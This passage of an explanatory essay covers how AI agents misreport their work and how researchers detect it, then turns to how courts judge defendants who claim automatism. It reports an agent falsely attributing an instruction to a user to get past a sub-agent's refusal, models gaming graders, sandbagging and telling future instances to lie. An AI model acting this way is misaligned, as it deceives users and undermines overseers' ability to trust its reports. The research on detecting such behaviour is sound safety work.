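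In another incident, the user had told Fable 5.1 only to "post" a code review. A sub-agent refused because a message from another agent does not count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new sub-agent with an instruction written in the user's name, which falsely stated that the user had written the review comments. A separate safeguard blocked the command. If the command had gone through, the second sub-agent could have reported in good faith that it had acted on the user's direct instruction, because nothing in its context would have contradicted this. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 may be slightly more prone than Mythos 5 to distort what users want when it instructs sub-agents, but notes that changes to its own safeguards and instructions could explain the difference.

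## Training models to report honestly and checking reports against logs

Many of the false claims in ordinary coding sessions were about things the agent had a record of, so keeping more records would not have prevented them. Some researchers therefore train models to report more honestly, while others check a model's report against records it did not write.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way for a model to admit what went wrong separately from its answer. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks it for a *confession*, a report on that answer. In the confession, the model lists every instruction and goal, stated or implied, that the answer should have met, judges whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

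During training, the model's answer receives a reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the answer's reward. A model that cheats on a programming test and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for the admission.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to make it misbehave, for example by cheating or breaking instructions. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all its answers. Particle.news' *OpenAI Tests 'Confession' Channel to Get AI Models to Admit Misbehavior* gives the average probability of a confession as 74.3%. That figure probably covers only answers with misbehaviour, in which case the model failed to confess to about a quarter of its misbehaviour.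 This is compatible with the 4.4% figure, which is a share of all answers. For example, if a model misbehaves in 17 of 100 answers and confesses to 13, the other four are 4% of all answers but 24% of those with misbehaviour.

OpenAI also tested whether confessions stay honest when the judge is easy to fool. In one task, the user asked for a letter from a famous chef that alternated between 12-word and 18-word sentences. A weaker model that was bad at counting judged both the letter and the confession. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, and the judge caught fewer wrong counts as training went on. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure to follow the word counts.

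Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this happens because honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. If the model then denies cheating, it might also trick the confession judge half the time. But if the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time, admitting it earns more on average. An honest admission is easy to write because the model can show how it cheated, and easy to check because the judge only has to look at the fault the model points out instead of searching the whole answer.

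The argument works best for deliberate misbehaviour that leaves evidence, such as a wrong word count. A judge may find it harder to confirm an admission about one of several hundred tool calls. OpenAI's tests also tempted the model to misbehave in its answers but not to lie in its confessions, so they provide little evidence about whether the training would overcome a strong motive to conceal something.

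The most important result for acts outside a system's awareness is that almost all the missing confessions came from confusion, not from an attempt to mislead. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty does not help a model admit a mistake it does not know about. OpenAI's cases are also easier than the payments repair, because the model was reporting on an answer it had written itself, whereas the orchestrator would have to confess to a disabled test that appears nowhere in its context.

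Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. But the results got worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the prompt warned that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the failed confessions, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below the threshold.

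A confession also covers only what its format requires. Barak and colleagues accept that a model might answer honestly "but not to questions we did not know to ask for". Written reasoning has no fixed format, so it may reveal a problem nobody anticipated. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the model's reasoning. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning.

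### An honest persona and other training methods

While confessing, a model can draw on activations from when it wrote the answer. Barak and colleagues hope this lets it report on the answer better than an outsider could, but they have not yet compared confessions about a model's own transcripts with confessions about another model's.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) compared a model with an outside reviewer in *Split Personality Training*. They trained an "honest persona" into an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers, so it cannot affect the answer. The researchers then switch it on and ask the model to review its answer.

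The test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented preferences of its grader, such as a liking for irrelevant population figures, and to deny doing so. Half the responses showed this behaviour.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses caught | Clean responses passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, adapter off | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
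| The model with its honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The ordinary Llama was not trained as a reviewer, which could explain part of its lower score. The written reviews are better evidence of private knowledge, because they often named the invented preferences although none of them appeared in the persona's training data. But these preferences are habits stored in the model's weights. When Dietz and colleagues kept the adapter from altering the activations behind the original answer, accuracy fell to between 85% and 87%. The best results therefore did not depend on reading the exact activations that produced the answer, and the test does not show that a persona could recall a particular event.

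Researchers have also tested whether models can learn to disclose hidden habits. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes *self-report fine-tuning*, which trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them. Afterwards, the model tended to reveal a hidden objective when questioned, even if its prompt pressed it to keep the objective secret. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a single adapter on many copies of a model, each with a different planted behaviour, to make any copy describe its own behaviour. One group of copies answered maths questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers then tested the adapter on copies that were not used to train it.

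Developers may also be able to avoid teaching dishonesty. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to predict, before training starts, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it cannot support. Its experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, a coding task and grade-school maths.

### Reading activations

A model that misreports something may still represent it internally. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests whether such models can state information that is present in the activations but not in the text. A *natural language autoencoder* uses one model to describe activations in English and another to reconstruct them from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured something about the activations. *Evaluating and Improving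 Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether the descriptions reveal when a model has hidden knowledge, was misled by a hint, or fabricated something without disclosing it. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but some fell with longer training.

These descriptions are also model-written reports and can be wrong. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots, where a concept is present in the activations but the oracle does not mention it. An oracle can also answer correctly without adding anything that a reader of the text wouldn't already know. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Natural language autoencoders could have a similar weakness, since their training starts with summaries of the text that came before each activation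 (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, do without a description. They trained a linear probe to estimate the risk that an agent's final report claims a success the run does not support. At each step of a job, they record the activations at the last token the model reads before it starts writing. The probe combines three sets of these:

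- activations from the first step, when the model has just read the task
- an average over the last two or three steps before the report, with more weight on later steps
- activations from the step that produces the report

To monitor a job in progress, the researchers treat the current step as if it were the last.

They used the impossible tasks that Guo and colleagues designed, along with similar tasks that agents could complete. The data covered 3,210 runs by three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 940 of them ended in an unfaithful report. The probe gave an unfaithful run a higher risk score than a faithful one 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. The better language-model judge did so 83% to 84% of the time, although both judges tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, are now old.

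When the risk score passed 0.5, the software prompted the agent to review its history and correct any unsupported claims. Under a prompt that pressed the agent to finish the task, unfaithful reports fell from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma3-12B and from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B. Asking for honesty instead lowered the rates to 37.7% and 33.1%, and combining the honesty prompt with the probe lowered them to 14.0% and 9.8%.

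Every unfaithful run came from an impossible task, while many faithful runs came from tasks that worked. The probe may therefore partly detect that a task is going badly, which would still be a useful warning. But it could not have detected the disabled refund test, because the orchestrator's activations depend on the text it has read.

### Checking claims against the log

To check a model's report independently, a company needs a record that the model did not write. This rules out the summaries a model writes during compaction. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that used such summaries to plant instructions for its later self in 27 cases during training. In some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed, models told future instances of themselves to lie.

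A program can settle some of an agent's claims without judgement. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes several such checks. If an agent claims it called a tool, the program looks for the call in the log entries the agent cites. If the agent claims it never called the tool, the program has to search all the recorded calls. The program can also compare the arguments in the log with those in the report. Claims that need interpretation go to a language model.

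These checks can be more reliable than human annotators. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) re-examines 18 cases in which annotators disagreed with a program that compared agents' claims with their tool calls and the final state. Replaying the correct tool calls supported the program in 16 cases and the annotators in none, and two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the annotators had accepted a plausible result that the agent described without calling any tool.

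Most claims in coding reports need more interpretation to check. Yang and colleagues, who found unfaithful claims in more than a third of ordinary reports, built FaithDetector to find them automatically. It gives GPT-6 Astra the full report and the record of the session up to that point, without any later complaints or corrections. The model picks out checkable claims, compares each with the record and returns a verdict with evidence, using the error types from the team's earlier analysis as a guide.

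Yang and colleagues compared the verdicts with their own labels for 2,356 claims in 409 reports. FaithDetector's *precision* on unfaithful claims, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 90.93%. Its *recall*, the share of unfaithful claims it caught, was 86.98%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 88.91% for unfaithful claims, and the same calculation gives 97.21% for faithful claims. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the two scores, 93.06%, so the rarer unfaithful claims count as much as the faithful ones.

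As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. Its macro-F1 was 80.42%, and it caught only 59.71% of the unfaithful claims. In one report, an agent had described a list as having "infinite scroll" when users had to press a button to load more items. FaithDetector caught this error, which the baseline missed. But FaithDetector also rejected a claim that installing some software had created a particular file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The researchers had accepted that claim, since the installation normally creates the file.

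This result is much better than the one Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got from their model judge, which barely agreed with hand coding. However, the comparison favours FaithDetector because its guidance came from errors in the same SWE-chat collection, and the labels may share some of its mistakes. FaithDetector also checks claims only against the session's record, as the labelling did, so it would miss an error that left no trace there.

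### Linking a claim to its evidence

An accurate log entry can appear to support a false claim. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The log contained a successful health check, but it was for an older version, and the new one had not started yet. A link from the claim to that entry would have looked convincing.

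The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes the evidence an agent cites from the evidence that supports its claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose linking each claim to its exact place in the answer, the source passage it relies on, the steps that led to it, and the version of the source the agent used. A program can then detect whether someone has attached a genuine citation to a different claim, run or version. Deciding whether the passage supports the claim still requires a separate judgement.

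Each claim also needs enough evidence to settle it. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) adds that the system must specify the full set of records in advance, because otherwise nobody can tell whether one is missing. When the evidence is insufficient, its method gives no verdict.

Agents could make their reports easier to check by stating what they tested and what they did not. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an agent started a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that the plugin should now start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. The researchers suggest that the agent should have reported the successful test and said that it had not yet tried the real program. They warn against scoring reports only for false claims, because an agent could then score well by leaving out real achievements along with doubtful ones.

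### Comparing reported calls with intercepted calls

A harness can make its records hard to forge by signing them with a secret key that the model cannot access. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a harness that signs a receipt for every tool call. Each receipt lists the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. If the model mentions a call that never happened, no valid receipt exists for it.

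Basu tested this on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 without. The system caught 91% of the errors overall and 94.2% of the invented tool calls, and it raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones. If an agent runs tools outside the harness's control, there are no receipts, so Basu relies on checks such as reopening the web pages the agent cites. These checks caught 78.4% of invented sources.

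Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, compare the agent's own record of its work with three logs it cannot alter. One program copies every message between the agent and its tool servers, another logs the commands it runs, and a third watches for changes to files. After the job, a script looks for calls that only the agent recorded, which may be invented, and calls that the agent left out. The script also compares the inputs to each call. One agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn. The script summarizes the comparison as a score from 0 to 1, but Vispute and Kadam have not yet measured how many errors this method catches.

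Even a complete log can be too long to use. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logs of real coding sessions, each ending where the user objected to something the agent had decided. The models had to identify the decision and the evidence for it. In one session, the agent's cleanup code risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. Organising each log into a graph that links requests, actions and responses improved most results, but none of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure in this test.

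### What logs leave out

A log records an agent's actions but not their internal causes. Vispute and Kadam describe two runs in which an agent checks the same part of a faulty database. In one, it is working through every layer of the system in turn, and in the other, it has noticed a clue in the error message. The tool calls are identical, so the log cannot show which reason applied. The agent can write its reason down, but that is also a self-report.

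Tools can also fail without leaving a trace in the log. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, lists empty results, cut-off data and out-of-date copies that agents treat as successes, and notes that people seldom rerun a call independently to check it. A signed receipt does not catch these failures, because it confirms only what the tool returned. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims with the highest trust rating were wrong, mostly because the tool's own output was wrong. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes how a digital fingerprint and an outside timestamp can show that an approval record has not changed since a given time. They cannot show that the record was accurate to begin with, so preserving Fable 5.1's approval record this way would also have preserved the words it falsely attributed to the user.

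Delegation can break the link between an action and the request behind it. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent gives a task to another, which fetches sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call but not who gave it the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that investigators may have to match events from several agents with different log formats, that agents along the way may shorten or drop the original request, and that some logs may no longer exist. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that investigators cannot generally tell from ordinary audit logs and traces which actions belong to which delegated task, so the system has to record this during the work. *SARC* (2026) proposes that every log entry name who requested, planned and executed the action, details that a summary such as "the agent decided" leaves out.

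A log that could settle questions about the payments repair would therefore need to meet several requirements:

1. The harness writes the entries, and no agent can change them.
2. The log covers every tool call by every agent, so that a missing entry is evidence that a call did not happen.
3. Each entry contains the full input and output and identifies the version of the code or data involved.
4. Each entry names the agent that acted, the agent that delegated the task and the original request.
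5. For tools that change data, the log includes a check of the data before and after.

### Both approaches in the payments repair

Suppose the company trains its agents to confess and also keeps such a log.

| Question | Orchestrator's confession | Sub-agent's confession | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone disable a test? | It could say that it did not check | It could admit this | The change to the test file answers this |
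| Did the import lose records? | It could say that it did not compare the data | It has no information | A count before and after the import answers this |
| Why did the sub-agent disable the test? | It has no information | It could give a reason, possibly a wrong one | At most, the log contains a reason the sub-agent wrote down |

The sub-agent is the better one to ask about the disabled test, because the edit is in its context. If the harness passed the sub-agent's confession to the orchestrator along with its final message, the orchestrator would have a record of the edit when it wrote its report. Nobody seems to have tested confessions in a chain of agents like this. The import tool is ordinary software and cannot produce a confession, so the company has to count the records.

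The company could also use the log to train its agents, by rewarding reports that match it. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. They cite a project in which a model that simulated tool results learned to insert assurances of success. These raised its scores from a model judge without making its predictions more accurate. The company would therefore need to keep some checks out of training, to tell whether its agents had become more honest or only better at passing the checks they were trained on.

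## How courts judge people who say they acted without awareness

Criminal courts sometimes have to decide whether a defendant who harmed someone knew what he was doing at the time. He may say that he was asleep, concussed or having a seizure. He has an obvious reason to lie, and even if he is honest, he can say little about an act he was unaware of. There is no execution log of a human mind, so courts have had to settle what other evidence they need, who has to prove what, and when to hold people responsible even if their account is true. English courts follow a Northern Irish decision, while Canadian courts started from similar principles but later put a heavier burden of proof on the defendant.

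### The voluntary-act requirement

In December 1960 George Bratty strangled 18-year-old Josephine Fitzsimmons after driving her to buy sweets. He told the police that he had "some terrible feeling, and then a sort of a blackness", but in the same statement he described throwing her into the back of the car, tightening a stocking round her neck and leaving her at the side of the road. His lawyers argued first that he had acted as an automaton, and otherwise that he could not form the intent for murder or was insane. The only cause they suggested was psychomotor epilepsy, in which a person may act without awareness during a seizure. The trial judge let the jury consider only the insanity defence. The jury rejected it and convicted him, and the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, upheld the conviction in *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961).

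Lord Denning, one of the judges, gave the definition of automatism that English lawyers still quote most often. He wrote that "No act is punishable if it is done involuntarily". An act is involuntary if it is "done by the muscles without any control by the mind", as in a spasm or convulsion, or if the person is not conscious of what he is doing, as in concussion or sleepwalking. The prosecution has to prove that the act was voluntary, along with the other elements of the crime, so a defendant who pleads automatism is denying that he committed the crime. Lord Morris, another of the judges, thought that violence by a sleepwalker could not really be considered that person's act.

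Denning also said that an act does not count as automatism merely because the person cannot remember it, could not resist an impulse or did not foresee the consequences.

Canadian law puts less weight on consciousness. In *R. v. Stone (B.T.)* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada called voluntariness, rather than consciousness, the key legal element of automatism. It defined automatism as a state of impaired consciousness in which a person can act but has no voluntary control over the action. The court avoided the word "unconscious" because, according to the expert evidence, doctors use it for someone who is "flat on the floor". The Saskatchewan Court of Appeal still used this definition in 2024, in a passage reproduced in *L'intoxication extrême s'apparentant à l'automatisme* (2025).

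### Forgetting an act and not controlling it

A person can forget an act they controlled, or remember one they did not control.

| | Controlled the act | Did not control the act |
|---|---|---|
| **Remembers it** | Most ordinary acts | A muscle spasm |
| **Does not remember it** | A driver who was awake but has forgotten the crash | A sleepwalker who wakes with no memory of the night |

Only the acts in the right-hand column can be automatism. Denning wrote that loss of memory is never a defence in itself if the person was conscious at the time. A blow to the head during a crash can erase a driver's memory of the minutes before it, and a very drunk person may hold a conversation without forming a lasting memory of it. Memory loss is weak evidence of automatism because the awake driver and the sleepwalker can both truthfully say "I don't know what happened", and a liar can say the same.

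Even a defendant who remembers the act may be wrong about whether he controlled it. Claydon (2015), in *Reforming automatism and insanity*, points out that people are unaware of most of the movements in their ordinary actions, so they may struggle to tell an involuntary act from a habitual one. The defendant's explanation may also be a sincere guess, like those of Nisbett and Wilson's participants, so a court cannot rely on it just because he seems honest.

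### Evidence beyond the defendant's word

In the English case of *Hill v Baxter* (1958), a driver accused of dangerous driving said he had become unconscious at the wheel. The magistrates believed and acquitted him, but a higher court ruled that they had no evidence to justify the acquittal. One of its judges, Lord Goddard, thought the driver should have to prove automatism because only he could know whether it was true. Another, Mr Justice Devlin, thought it unreasonable to make the prosecution rule out sleepwalking, trances and blackouts in every case. He did not see how a layperson could "distinguish the genuine from the fraudulent" without medical or scientific help.

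*Bratty* divided the question into two stages.

1. The court presumes that the act was voluntary. To displace this presumption, there must be evidence from which a jury could reasonably infer that it was involuntary. The judge decides whether there is enough.
2. If there is, the jury has to acquit unless the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that the act was voluntary.

The defendant's own word is rarely enough at the first stage. Denning quoted another judge's remark that a blackout is "one of the first refuges of a guilty conscience". A claim of concussion needs evidence of a severe blow shortly beforehand, and a claim of sleepwalking needs some credible support.

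Bratty's medical evidence did not help him. His own expert considered psychomotor epilepsy practically the only possibility, while a specialist for the prosecution thought it extremely unlikely. All the doctors agreed that the epilepsy would be a disease of the mind, which made it evidence of insanity, and a defendant has to prove insanity under English law. Without the epilepsy, the court had only his headaches, some odd behaviour and his own description of the blackness.

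Canadian law requires more. Bert Stone stabbed his wife 47 times after she insulted him, he said. He testified that he felt a "whoosh" sensation, and that when his eyes focused again he was holding a hunting knife. He hid her body, left a note for his stepdaughter and flew to Mexico. He remembered after a dream there that he had stabbed her twice before the sensation began. The jury convicted him of manslaughter, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four.

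According to the summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (1999), a defendant must always support a claim of automatism with psychiatric evidence. *The Sleepwalking Drunk Driver* (2017), a legal commentary, explains several of the other factors the majority listed for the judge to weigh.

- **The trigger.** A severe shock makes the claim more plausible than a minor one.
- **Bystanders.** Witnesses may have noticed that the defendant looked glassy-eyed, unresponsive or distant.
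- **Medical history.** Earlier episodes count for more if they resemble the alleged one.
- **Motive.** A crime that makes no sense without automatism supports the claim, while a motive weakens it.
- **The victim.** The court asks whether the person who was attacked had also triggered the episode, as Stone said his wife had.

These factors are only indirect evidence of the defendant's mental state. They help the court judge whether the other evidence fits his account better than it fits a deliberate attack. They can also mislead, since an angry person may look glassy-eyed and a deliberate killer may have a motive that nobody discovers.

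The majority also shifted the burden of proving automatism, so a defendant in Canada now has to show that he probably acted involuntarily. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 30% chance that he did. Courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt, but under the *Bratty* rule this jury should probably acquit, while under *Stone* it has to reject the defence. McSherry (2000), in *R v Stone [1999] 2 SCR 290*, called this change a radical departure from earlier cases. The majority accepted that the rule limits the constitutional presumption of innocence but considered the limit justified, partly because people can fake automatism.

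The four dissenting judges thought the prosecution should still have to prove voluntariness. In their view, Stone either had been unconscious during the killing or was lying at his trial, and a jury could decide which as well as anyone.

### The Parks case

The best-known successful sleepwalking defence came from Canada before *Stone*, when the prosecution still had to disprove automatism. In May 1987 Kenneth Parks, aged 23, fell asleep on his sofa near Toronto. He then drove 23 kilometres to the home of his parents-in-law, choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in *R. v. Parks* (1992).

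The five experts who testified for Parks agreed that he had been sleepwalking. The prosecution had its own experts in the courtroom but called none of them. Several of Parks's relatives had a history of sleepwalking or other sleep problems. He got on well with his parents-in-law, and his mother-in-law called him a "gentle giant". He had gambling debts and had stolen about $30,000 from his employer, but he had nothing to gain from the attack. He was due to have supper with the couple that day to discuss his problems.

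*Homicidal Somnambulism* (Broughton, Billings and colleagues, 1994) describes how the defence experts reached their conclusion. The sleep specialist was sceptical at first. Brain scans and recordings showed no sign of epilepsy, and the psychiatrists found no psychosis. Nothing suggested that Parks had recently taken drugs. He had not slept the previous night and was under severe stress, both of which may have helped bring on the episode. Tendons in both his hands had been cut through, but he remembered feeling no pain until several minutes after he reached the police station.

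Parks remembered his mother-in-law's frightened face, some children shouting and a knife in his hands as he sat in the car, but neither the drive to the house nor the attacks. This account stayed the same through at least seven interviews with doctors, psychologists, police and lawyers.

That consistency could come from honesty or from a carefully maintained lie. The family history is harder to fake, but it shows only that Parks was more likely than most people to sleepwalk, not that he did so that night. Nobody recorded his brain activity during the attack, and Broughton and colleagues call the episode "presumed sleepwalking". Their team included several of the defence experts and two of Parks's lawyers, so their report is not an independent review. Still, the defence did not have to prove that he was asleep, because a reasonable doubt that he had acted voluntarily was enough for the jury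 to acquit him.

When Parks arrived at the police station, he told the officers that he had just killed two people and that it was all his fault, though his father-in-law was alive. Parks may have inferred what he had done from what he saw after he woke up. If so, his confession would be no better than any other inference as evidence that he had been aware of the attack.

### Partial control

In English law, automatism requires a complete loss of voluntary control. In the leading case, *Attorney-General's Reference (No 2 of 1992)*, a lorry driver drifted onto the hard shoulder of a motorway and hit a stationary van, killing two people. A psychologist testified that he had been "driving without awareness", a trance-like state that long, monotonous roads can bring on, and the jury acquitted him. The Court of Appeal held that "impaired, reduced or partial control is not enough" (quoted in Claydon).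 It ruled that the judge should not have let the jury consider automatism, because the psychologist's own evidence showed that the driver still had some control.

Earlier driving cases were equally strict. In *Broome v Perkins* (1987), a diabetic with low blood sugar drove erratically for about five miles. He swerved away from one vehicle and braked behind others, and the court took this as proof that he was controlling the car at least some of the time.

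The rule also excludes people who act on impulses they would normally resist. In *McGhee* (2013), a man attacked people at an off-licence after mixing alcohol with a sleeping drug. The Court of Appeal held that losing one's inhibitions is not automatism. In *Coley* (2013), a man stabbed his neighbour after heavy cannabis use, and the same judge distinguished involuntary acts from irrational ones. The man may have been deluded, but he had chosen to dress for the intrusion, arm himself and find the keys.

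The English test would make many sleepwalking claims hard to sustain if courts applied it strictly. Parks drove 23 kilometres, which requires steering and braking, and the Canadian courts still accepted that he had acted involuntarily. If both results are right, voluntary control has to mean more than coordinated movement that responds to the surroundings.

### Blame for losing control

A person can have no control during an act and still be to blame for getting into that state. Lawyers call this *prior fault*. The court then asks what the person knew about the risk earlier, when they were aware of what they were doing.

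In *R v Quick* (1973), a nurse with diabetes attacked a patient. He had taken insulin, drunk alcohol and eaten little, and he said that low blood sugar had left him unaware of what he was doing. The Court of Appeal in England accepted that this could be automatism and quashed his conviction because the trial judge had wrongly treated it as insanity. But it added that people cannot rely on an incapacity they bring on themselves, or one they could reasonably have foreseen, for instance from skipping meals while taking insulin. The jury never got to consider whether Quick was at fault.

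*R v Bailey* (1983) made the rule more lenient. Bailey, also a diabetic, took sugar and water but no food, then hit his former partner's new boyfriend with an iron bar. The Court of Appeal held that carelessness about food does not always rule out automatism. For crimes that require a specific intent, such as wounding with intent to cause serious harm, self-induced automatism can still be a defence because the person lacked that intent. For other assaults, the prosecution must show that the person was reckless, for example because they knew that missing a meal could make them aggressive or uncontrollable. The court thought many diabetics would not know this. It upheld Bailey's conviction anyway because his evidence of automatism was too weak.

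Courts assume that everyone knows the dangers of drink and illegal drugs. In *R v Lipman* (1969), a man who had taken LSD killed his girlfriend while believing he was fighting snakes. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter, which does not require an intention to kill.

The New York Court of Appeals reached a similar result in *People v Decina* (1956) by treating the decision to drive as the culpable act. Emil Decina had an epileptic seizure at the wheel, and his car killed four children. The court allowed a charge of criminal negligence because he had allegedly driven alone despite knowing he was prone to seizures. It still ordered a new trial because the first trial had admitted confidential information he had given a hospital doctor.

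The advantage of this approach is that the court doesn't have to work out what the defendant was aware of during the seizure. Evidence of what he knew beforehand, such as earlier attacks or medical warnings, is usually easier to find. But judges can disagree about how much warning is enough. In *R v Marison* (1997), an English driver's earlier accident during an attack of low blood sugar helped defeat his defence. In *R v Gilbert* (2006), another English driver had already had three such attacks without warning and had not checked her blood sugar as advised, but the judge directed the jury to acquit her.

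### Internal and external causes

English law divides automatism into two kinds according to its cause. If an external factor such as a blow to the head caused it, the defendant goes free. If the cause was internal, the law usually treats it as a disease of the mind, and the defendant has to rely on the insanity defence. Under rules that date from 1843, he must prove that he did not know what he was doing or did not know that it was wrong.

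| English case | Cause of the alleged automatism | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| *R v Quick* (1973) | Low blood sugar after taking insulin | External |
| *R v Sullivan* (1983) | Epileptic seizure | Internal |
| *R v Hennessy* (1989) | High blood sugar after not taking insulin | Internal |
| *R v T* (1990) | Trauma after a rape | External |
| *R v Burgess* (1991) | Sleepwalking | Internal |

In *Sullivan*, a man kicked an elderly friend while recovering from a seizure. The House of Lords held that a disease of the mind is anything that impairs reason, memory or understanding, even if the cause is physical and the effect is brief. In *Hennessy*, a man took a car while disqualified from driving. He blamed stress as well as diabetes, but the Court of Appeal held that ordinary stress and anxiety are not external causes. In *Burgess*, a man attacked a sleeping neighbour with a bottle and a video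 recorder. His sleepwalking had no external cause, so the Court of Appeal treated it as insanity, although Denning had used sleepwalking as an example of automatism.

The distinction exists to protect the public. Denning argued that a person whose illness makes him violent without his knowledge may do it again, and that a plain acquittal would leave him free to do so. Someone who has been hit on the head is less likely to have another episode. An internal cause therefore leads to a special verdict, "not guilty by reason of insanity". The defendant is not convicted, and the court can order hospital treatment, order supervision in the community, or release him without conditions.

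Before 1991 the special verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity meant indefinite detention in hospital. Quick, Sullivan and Hennessy all said they had been unaware of their actions, but the threat of detention led them to plead guilty after their trial judges ruled that insanity was their only defence.

The cause of an episode is a poor guide to whether it will happen again. A diabetic who takes insulin and forgets to eat may make the same mistake next week, but *Quick* allows a full acquittal, while a diabetic who forgets the insulin has to plead insanity. Even English courts do not always apply the distinction. Brian Thomas was tried for murder in 2009 after killing his wife in his sleep. As Claydon recounts, sleep experts for both sides agreed that his behaviour was consistent with automatism. The prosecution sought the special verdict but dropped the request because it saw no purpose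 in sending him to a psychiatric hospital, and the jury found him not guilty.

Canadian judges have treated the internal-cause test as one factor among several. In *Parks*, Justice La Forest found it unhelpful for sleepwalking because sleep blurs the difference between internal and external causes. A noise that would hardly disturb someone awake may affect a sleeper differently. He also considered the risk of another attack, which the experts thought very unlikely, and agreed with the acquittal. Two of the nine judges wanted the trial judge to consider an order restricting Parks's behaviour after his release, but the others refused.

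*Stone* made a plain acquittal much harder to obtain. Canadian judges now start by assuming that automatism comes from a disease of the mind, and consider the cause and the risk of recurrence. If the alleged cause is a psychological shock, they ask whether a normal person might have reacted the same way. In *R. v. Luedecke (J.)*, a later case about a sleep disorder, the Ontario Court of Appeal set aside an acquittal and ordered a new trial limited to whether the defendant should receive a plain acquittal or a mental-disorder verdict. It described a strong preference for the mental-disorder verdict. *Mental Disorder and Automatism* explains that after such a verdict, the person can face detention or conditions on their release for as long as they remain a significant danger.

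Brudner objects in *Insane Automatism* that this allows the state to detain innocent people for what they might do. He gives the example of a healthy football player who harms someone while unconscious after a blow to the head. Under *Stone*, courts consider whether the trigger is likely to recur, so the player may have to accept a mental-disorder verdict unless he gives up the sport. A court would probably not send him to hospital, but he would still carry the label and face a review of whether he was dangerous.

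Brudner argues that a free society doesn't lock up sane people because they seem likely to commit crimes. It can treat an acquitted person differently only if a mental disorder severely impairs their general capacity to make their own decisions. He would therefore limit "disease of the mind" to disorders that leave a person generally unable to appreciate the foreseeable consequences of their actions or to understand information they need to pursue their own well-being. The football player would go free, as would most people with epilepsy or diabetes. The obvious drawback is that someone who is competent by day but violent in their sleep would also go free. Brudner accepts this as the limit of the protection a free society can offer.

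### Why automatism excuses

Most people agree that someone like Parks should not go to prison if he was asleep. They disagree about why, and the reason matters in borderline cases such as the lorry driver's.

The legal theorist Robert Schopp argued in 1991 that people in a state of automatism cannot connect what they are doing with the rest of their minds. According to Levy and Bayne's summary of his view in *Doing without deliberation* (2004), a sleepwalker's beliefs and desires may cause an action, but the action is not fully the sleepwalker's own because they are unaware that it conflicts with their other desires, moral beliefs and self-image.

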